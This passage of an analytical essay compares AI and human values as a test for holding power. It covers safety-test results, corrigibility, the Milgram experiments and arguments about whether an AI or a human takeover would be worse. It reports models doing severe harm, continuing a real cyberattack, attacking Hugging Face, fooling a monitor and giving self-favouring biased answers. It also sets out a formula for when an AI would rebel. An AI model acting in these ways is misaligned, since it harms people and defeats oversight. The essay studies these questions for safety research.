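| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
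| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models did much better than Mythos 5, but on severe harm Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns against ranking the models too finely, because the results depend on details of how the automated tester works. It also thinks the rates of severe harm are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model did severe harm in the first simulation, it had expressed the correct belief that something about the situation was fake. This makes it hard to learn from the simulation how the same model would treat real people.

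Better instruments don't ensure that researchers test for the right thing. Anthropic did not foresee misconduct this severe from its pre-release tests because none of them combined mixed signals about whether the situation was real with a task that had no legitimate solution. When one of its newer monitors was tried on the Mythos 5 incident, it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The July report contained a similar mistake, and Anthropic now says the report relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

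Rare behaviour also takes many trials to find. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the behaviours behind a real incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. An automated tester elicited all four kinds of behaviour in a different model, but some took far more trials than others. A tester who gave up early could have declared the model safe. A model that passes may also change later. After a study in which AI systems searched for better ways to train values, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not checked whether the improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks.

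### Counting the good cases

Carlsmith's complaint about one-sided evidence applies to most of these results. For example, he says pessimists treated Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that it is hard to give AI good values, but don't treat the scarcity of similar cases since then as a sign that it is easy.

He is right, although a good case and a bad one need not count equally. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with a sound character behaves well in 99.9% of conversations and a model with a flawed character in 99%. The flawed model is ten times as likely to behave badly in a given conversation, but the sound model is only slightly more likely to behave well, so it takes about 250 good conversations to offset the evidence from one bad one. Popular models have that many every few seconds, so a pessimist who disregards them is ignoring a lot of evidence.

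The calculation assumes that the flawed model has some chance of showing its flaw in each conversation. If the flaw appears only under temptation, both models are equally likely to behave well when not tempted, so even a billion examples of such behaviour can't distinguish them. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four it knew of. Most of those transcripts surely offered no similar opportunity to misbehave, so the rate of four in 481 million doesn't show how a model behaves when it has one. When researchers deliberately created the opportunity, Mythos 5 did severe harm in most runs. Better evidence for optimism would therefore be a count of the occasions on which a model could have gained something by behaving badly and didn't, such as the runs in which Mythos 5.1 stayed inside its closed environment.

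Some bad cases also look like good ones. Evans regards the helpfulness of today's chatbots as a real success for existing methods, but not one reliable enough for much more powerful systems. Qureshi's summary describes one of his findings about subtle bias. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. A user who received just one of those estimates would have had no reason to complain and would probably have considered it a good answer.

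## Whether human values would pass the test set for AI

Tests of language models have found favouritism, recklessness and a gap between the models' stated values and their choices. How much these faults matter depends on how good an AI's values have to be. The strictest standard comes from the fragility of value, the idea that pursuing slightly wrong values to the extreme would leave almost nothing of worth. If that is right, a model with one serious flaw is unfit for great power, and quite possibly no human has ever been fit for it either.

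### Why a small error might ruin everything

In examples that Carlsmith collects, Yudkowsky defends the claim by imagining human values with one element removed at a time. People who never got bored might replay a single perfect experience forever. If they stopped caring about contact with reality, they might spend their lives in experience machines, imaginary devices that create a pleasant illusion of a life. If they stopped valuing consciousness, they might build a flourishing world with nobody to enjoy it. Yudkowsky thinks some losses like these would each be enough to make the future worthless.

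Carlsmith has not found a rigorous argument for the general claim. The closest he knows is "extremal Goodhart", a version of the rule that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Two sets of values can agree closely about the options people ordinarily have. But the option that scores highest on one set, out of a vastly larger range, will probably be strange, and it may be no better than a random option by the other set.

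Suppose Ann and Ben both value a life of friends and adventure at 10 points. Ben also values a life of unbroken bliss in a machine at 11 points, while Ann considers it worthless. As long as nobody can build the machine, they agree about every choice they face. But if Ben controlled the whole universe, and both kinds of life required the same resources, he would use all of it for machine lives. Ann would consider that future worthless, even though Ben values a machine life only 10% more than the life they both like.

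This result depends on how Ben's values add up. Suppose instead that the value of each kind of life grows only with the square root of the resources spent on it, so that more of the same matters less and less. Ben then maximises

10√a + 11√b,

where a is the share he spends on friends and adventure, b is the share he spends on machines, and the two add up to 1. He would put about 45% into friends and adventure, and Ann, counting in the same way, would find the result 67% as good as her ideal. They disagree exactly as much as before, but value is no longer fragile.

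### The same test for people

Carlsmith's 2024 essay turns this reasoning on humans. In outline:

1. Slightly wrong values, pursued to the extreme, produce a world of almost no worth.
2. Someone or something will eventually have the power to pursue its values to the extreme.
3. People's values differ from one another by more than slightly.
4. Nothing guarantees that people would agree once they had thought their values through.
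5. So, judged by any one person's values, most other people would ruin the future if they had that power.

Some evidence for the third premise comes from Carlsmith's friends, several of whom would be happy with a future of experience machines. If they would still think so after long reflection, Yudkowsky ought to regard them much as he regards an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Another example is the split between classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and often belong to the same blogging communities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

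The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, explains why such differences stay hidden. People devised their moral systems to fit the same everyday judgements, so the systems all agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. He compares them to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track for several stops. A passenger can take any train to those stops, but once the lines divide, the wrong train goes to the opposite side of the map. Taken to extremes, utilitarianism might call for a universe tiled with rats on heroin, and religious morality might call for singing hymns for ever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

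People don't need a moral theory to disagree this much. Bob and Sally each mostly want good things for themselves and their own families.

The fourth premise relies on a point Yudkowsky makes about AI. A mind with false beliefs makes wrong predictions, and can be corrected when those predictions fail. Nothing similar corrects a mind for having unusual values, so it could reflect for a very long time and settle on any of a huge number of consistent outlooks. This seems just as true of people. Even classical utilitarians might split into factions over which exact experience is the most pleasant, and each faction would see the universe the others wanted as a waste.

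The argument also applies to a person's own future self. Someone's values change a little when she reads a book or falls in love, so by the same reasoning she should refuse to trust the person she will be next year. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many people's values would lead to a much better outcome than a world of paperclips. He argues that anyone who uses these premises against AI has to modify one of them or explain why it doesn't apply to humans.

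### Replies that may also help AI

Humans have similar bodies and genes and grow up in overlapping cultures, while an AI shares only some of the culture. This difference is real, but classical and negative utilitarians share all of these things and still want opposite futures. An argument from this similarity needs an estimate of how much similarity is enough, and nobody has supplied one.

Perhaps people would agree on values if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. If it is true, an AI model might also start close enough to us to reach the same values. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith doubts that the characters today's models play are very far outside the human range, and suggests that some may be closer to certain ideals of virtue than many people are.

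A more modest reply is that most people, even with total power, would at least leave everyone else alive. Values that include some concern for what others want are much less fragile. If Ben set aside a tenth of the universe for Ann to use as she liked, she would have a tenth of her ideal future instead of nothing, even in the version with no diminishing returns. But an AI could also have this kind of concern, and post-training rewards something like it. Carlsmith concedes that human niceness may have come from accidents that won't happen to AI, and that the right kind of niceness may be hard to achieve.

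The square-root example suggests another defence, since people seem to get less from each additional unit of most things. Carlsmith asks whether developers could give an AI values that level off in the same way. If they could, this defence would work equally well for humans and AIs.

The claim that human values are fragile may also be exaggerated. The AI researcher Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith quotes, points out that human faces could be called fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. A learner's errors are not random, so Yudkowsky's examples may describe errors that training would seldom produce.

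This objection directly favours AI, but drawing a typical face is different from finding the most extreme example of a concept. Carlsmith points out that a program can recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs and still rate a bizarre image as the most catlike possible. Chatbots asked for the most catlike picture produce an ordinary cat, but he leans towards a harsher test that would search for the image the network itself rates most highly.

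Only the appeal to common biology favours humans as such, and it is the vaguest of these replies. Anyone who thinks the other replies are good enough to defend human values should also accept them in defence of an AI's values.

### A standard that people could meet

People have never had to rely on all wanting the same thing, because laws, rivals and voters can stop them. Nobody has to find out what their neighbours would do with control of the universe. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith said that a human with that much power would be "not great" either. He therefore thinks people should stop asking whether an AI is fit to be a sovereign and aim for a corrigible AI.

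Carlsmith wants AI that doesn't take over at all, which is a different aim from building a sovereign with exactly the right values. Such a sovereign would still take over, because it could do more good in charge than by following the orders of confused humans, though it would use its power well afterwards.

To get it, he would have the AI judge certain actions directly, not by their results. An honest person in this sense refuses to lie now, even if her refusal will somehow lead her to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI could reject any action that involves resisting shutdown or seizing power, and then choose among the remaining actions on other grounds.

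Small errors should matter less in a rule such as honesty than in a goal for the whole future. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. Two people we trust probably have slightly different ideas of honesty too. The AI is dangerous only if the odd cases include one where lying would help it seize power. Carlsmith has seen arguments that slightly wrong goals lead to disaster, but no comparable argument about slightly wrong rules.

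It is less obvious that humans would pass as corrigible. They generally resist being killed or brainwashed, which are the nearest equivalents of shutdown and retraining. But Carlsmith notes that they don't try to wipe everybody out, so there must be ways to be safe without either ruling the world or behaving like a butler. He likes the idea of an AI that acts as a conscientious objector. It would refuse to help with something abhorrent but would not stop people from retraining it afterwards.

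That is still more than we ask of any employee, who can resign and whose values the company can't rewrite. The extra demand is fair only if a bad AI could do more damage than a bad employee, or if its values are harder to check.

Others think ordinary coexistence is a good enough model for AI. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay argued that if adding beings with different values made the rest of us worse off, population growth would be a disaster. Yet few of us would rather live in a world of 800 million people, even though each person would have ten times the share of power. The commenter doubted that adding billions of AIs somewhat smarter than humans would be worse for us, as long as they weren't warlike or united against us.

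But a balance of power protects only those who have some power. Carlsmith imagines a world where AIs with many different goals, some wanting staples and others thumbtacks, trade peacefully after the humans are gone. People survive among others who don't share their values partly because nobody has been strong enough to do without everyone else.

### Whether a capable AI would stay checked

Carlsmith describes an AI's choice to rebel in terms of four motives. Ambition is how much it wants the power, failure aversion how much it dreads a failed attempt, and inhibition how much it dislikes the means it would have to use. Satisfaction is how content it is with the best option that people allow it. He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how they interact. If p is the chance of success, the AI rebels when

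p × ambition − (1 − p) × failure aversion − inhibition > satisfaction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ambition is 100, failure aversion 50, inhibition 20 and satisfaction 10. With a 30% chance of success, the left side is −25 and the AI behaves well. With a 95% chance, the left side is 72.5 and the AI rebels, although none of its motives have changed. It switches to rebelling when the chance of success passes about 53%. If success were certain, this AI would stay loyal only with an inhibition of 90 or more.

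Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to be so powerful that it could take over with almost no difficulty, in which case even a little ambition would be enough to motivate it to do so. Carlsmith replies that this need not be true of AI with intermediate abilities, especially if people limit its options.

He also takes seriously the possibility that inhibitions will fail. An AI that wants money for its owner and dislikes lying may look for a way to gain power without lying, and a clever enough AI will probably find one. Forbidding more actions may just lead it to another loophole. An AI that cares too little about its rules will break them when the stakes are high, while one that cares too much may become so anxious about ever telling a lie that it is useless. Human ideals of virtue also leave loopholes, because an AI that followed them perfectly might still find a virtuous way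 to take over.

One comment on the 2025 essay pointed out that an AI that cared only about its reward would also behave well until it could escape. Another argued that an AI trained mostly to get results might learn to follow moral rules without making them part of its real aims, whereas people follow such rules because of how they want to see themselves.

At Carlsmith's talk, an audience member argued that corrigibility would not last. A corrigible AI lets people change its values, including in ways that make it less corrigible, but an incorrigible AI resists being changed back. If each new generation of AI had a 2% chance of making this one-way change, the change would more likely than not happen within 35 generations. Carlsmith answered that corrigible AIs could help people keep their successors corrigible, so the risk need not stay constant. He also hopes they would help people reach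 a safer position before many generations had passed.

Another questioner described a lab that has just invented a completely new kind of AI and has two months to put a million copies of it to work, after a rival country stole the lab's previous model. Carlsmith agreed that safety methods developed for one design might fail on another. His plan is to test an AI thoroughly at a fixed level of ability and only then give it more freedom. He compares this to getting to know a person whose brain has been copied into a computer, whom it would be foolish to give an untested intelligence drug on the day he started an important job.

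The worry about capable AI is therefore mostly about how quickly it gains power and ability, and the same worry would apply to a human who gained them as quickly. But AI seems much more likely than a human to gain them that quickly.

### Decency without a chance of being caught

When people are certain to succeed, failure aversion no longer restrains them, but inhibition still can. Whether human decency would survive absolute power therefore depends on which of the two has been keeping people decent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues both sides of this question, as a pessimist and as an optimist.

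The pessimist's first example is the desire for admiration. A superintelligent AI that wanted to be admired could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more. The second example is Byrnes's own honesty. When tempted to lie, Byrnes pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligent AI could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would have no such scene to picture. On this view, the desire for approval makes people cooperate only when they are roughly equal in power.

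The optimist replies that people also try to live up to Jesus, or to a cartoon character they love, who can't be brainwashed into liking them. Lee Kuan Yew had great, though not absolute, power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist also points out that Byrnes worries about lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, yet is hardly bothered about annoying someone by disagreeing in public, as long as he is confident that he is right. If he were mainly afraid of disapproval, one would expect the reverse. He seems to care about being honest and correct because he takes pride in it.

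The pessimist suspects that such pride needs to be reinforced by real encounters with people who might catch you, and points out that people do start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in a certain way. He has more hope for honesty that grows out of a love of understanding things than for honesty learned by pleasing someone, since a learner who wants to please will find it easier to seem honest than to be honest.

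None of this is strong evidence. Lee is one ruler, and introspection is a poor guide because a person who was honest out of fear might well experience that motive as pride. But the dialogue shows that the question is the same for humans and AI. Even the optimist can't show that ordinary people have the sturdier kind of honesty.

A second exchange concerns kindness. The pessimist fears that an AI that wanted people to feel good would gradually change society's norms until everyone accepted a life of drugged bliss. The optimist objects that normal people have compassion too and would not force anybody into an experience machine. The pessimist answers that humanity may eventually accept such a life anyway. The optimist thinks this would happen only because nobody is steering human culture, whereas a single powerful AI could see where its changes were leading and stop.

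### What people do under orders

No one has run an experiment on absolute power, but psychologists have tested how decent people behave in an unfamiliar situation. In 1961 and 1962, Stanley Milgram had volunteers at Yale act as "teachers" and give a "learner" an electric shock for each mistake, increasing in steps up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who, in the standard version, cried out from another room while an experimenter told the volunteer to continue.

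Of 40 volunteers in Milgram's obedience experiment, 25 (62.5%) continued to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read the plan had predicted that about one person in 800 would, so the actual rate was 500 times the predicted one, according to *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014). The psychiatrists knew a great deal about ordinary behavior, but this helped them very little in predicting what people would do in a new situation. Developers face the same difficulty when they try to predict a model's behavior in new situations from its everyday conversations.

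Milgram varied the set-up many times. Across 21 versions with 740 participants, 43.6% went to the maximum, but the differences between versions were enormous.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the volunteer read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Standard version | 25 of 40 |
| Volunteer held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter was called away and left the volunteer to continue | 9 of 40 |
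| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Volunteer chose the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

When people could choose the shock level, almost none of them gave the strongest shock. Their values seem to have been decent enough, but in many versions of the experiment they did not act on them. In the row with the absent experimenter, people did less harm when the authority had left the room. This is a problem for Byrnes's pessimist, because being watched makes people behave better only if the watcher wants them to.

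Other researchers have since found much the same. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, avoided most of the distress by stopping at 150 volts, when the learner first protests. The Psychologist reports that 70% of his volunteers were willing to go past this point, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. In the version Burger copied, 79% of the people who passed it went on to the end. At that rate, about 55% of his volunteers would have reached 450 volts, compared with 65% in the original.

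Fear of the consequences didn't restrain people much either. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* (2017), volunteers expected to take the learner's place later and be shocked for their own mistakes. Nearly all of them still did as they were told, though each group had only 20 people. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) describes work with about 800 volunteers, some of whom were ordered to give another person real shocks. Only 27 disobeyed, 21 of them to help others. Volunteers who followed such orders felt less empathy and less responsibility than those who were free to choose.

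Psychologists still argue about why this happens. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) lists several explanations, including a social norm against openly defying authority, the surprise of the situation, and people's tendency to carry on with whatever they have started. The last also seems to describe Claude Mythos 5, which continued a real cyberattack that it mistook for an exercise.

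Milgram's volunteers had no power of their own, so his experiments provide little evidence of how a dictator would behave, but more about how the people a dictator needs would. Human societies are safe partly because soldiers and officials can refuse to take part in a crime, and the results suggest that many would not refuse. More hopefully, only 4 of 40 volunteers obeyed to the end when two others refused, which suggests that a couple of people who refuse can change what most of the others do.

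### Whose takeover would be worse

Carlsmith thinks it may not be very hard to make an AI that is fitter than any human to rule the universe, though such an AI could still be unfit to rule it. Tom Davidson goes further in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which compares an AI that seizes power with a person who uses AI to do so.

Davidson expects AI to have better values than people on average. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life often still does, since nobody can watch what other people do all day or read their thoughts. Developers can monitor a model much more closely and try to reward only good behaviour. But the average AI and the average human are the wrong pair to compare, because neither is likely to seize power.

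He illustrates the problem with two bell curves. For a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, the average of everything below a cutoff t is

μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (t − μ) / σ,

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human values have an average of 0 and a spread of 1. AI values have a better average of 1, but we know so little about them that the spread is 3. If only those below −2 seize power, the humans who do so average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6. AI could have better values in general and still be the worse dictator.

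Davidson doesn't think the cutoff works like this, because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how far they respect laws and other people's freedom, and less on what they want in the long run. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but they might still have given it fairly good goals. Humans who seize power would probably be unusually narcissistic, callous and manipulative. They might also be sadistic or vengeful, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to be. Davidson allows that a dictator who felt secure would have less cause to mistreat people, and that a human could avoid stupid mistakes by taking advice from AI. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

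The weakest part of this case, as the Forethought essay acknowledges, is that it extrapolates from models whose later training was mainly about being helpful, harmless and honest. Training on automated tasks rewards things like tidy code and steady progress. An AI driven mostly toward those things might use the universe in a way that has almost no value to anybody. Developers have moved toward such training since the essay appeared, which makes its optimism about AI harder to share.

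Readers of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, the earlier version on LessWrong, argued about extinction. One said that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals could easily kill us all. Another replied that no human has ever been powerful enough to do without other people. This reader said that Hitler needed followers, but might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced everyone on Earth with beings he preferred. The first reader answered that even cruel people want love, fear or admiration from other humans, but the second thought AI companions could supply all of these. The first also thought a tyranny with a few survivors would be much better than extinction, because survivors might one day improve things, and the second disagreed. The first reader's view seems right unless the tyrant could make his rule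 permanent. Another participant pointed out that a dictator with advanced AI might become immortal and impossible to assassinate.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that human control of the future would be perhaps four times better than AI control. The main reason was that an AI's values might come from whatever helped it score well in training, which could make them bizarre. The commenter added that companies will shape AI for narrow commercial purposes, and that training can give an AI drives much more specific than a genome has room for. The commenter also expected other humans, after a great deal of reflection, to want roughly what the commenter would want.

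The other person in the discussion replied that humans also behave well to be rewarded, and that evolution didn't select them for goodness either. On resemblance, they argued that a modern AI, unlike people from the twelfth century, is like us in having learned from twenty-first-century culture. The commenter admitted to relying on messy intuitions, and agreed that training AIs specifically to be good successors would remove some of the worries.

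This estimate doesn't contradict Davidson, because it compares AI with human control in general, while he compares AI with the sort of human who would seize control. Someone could consistently prefer ordinary human government to AI but prefer AI to a tyrant.

The same commenter guessed that having sole control themselves would be about three times better than leaving it to humanity. By these estimates, handing the future from oneself to other people loses two thirds of its value, and handing it from people to AI loses three quarters of what is left. If value were as fragile as Yudkowsky says, either step could lose nearly everything. Someone who accepts these numbers has a reason to prefer human control, but distrusts AI only slightly more than they distrust other people.
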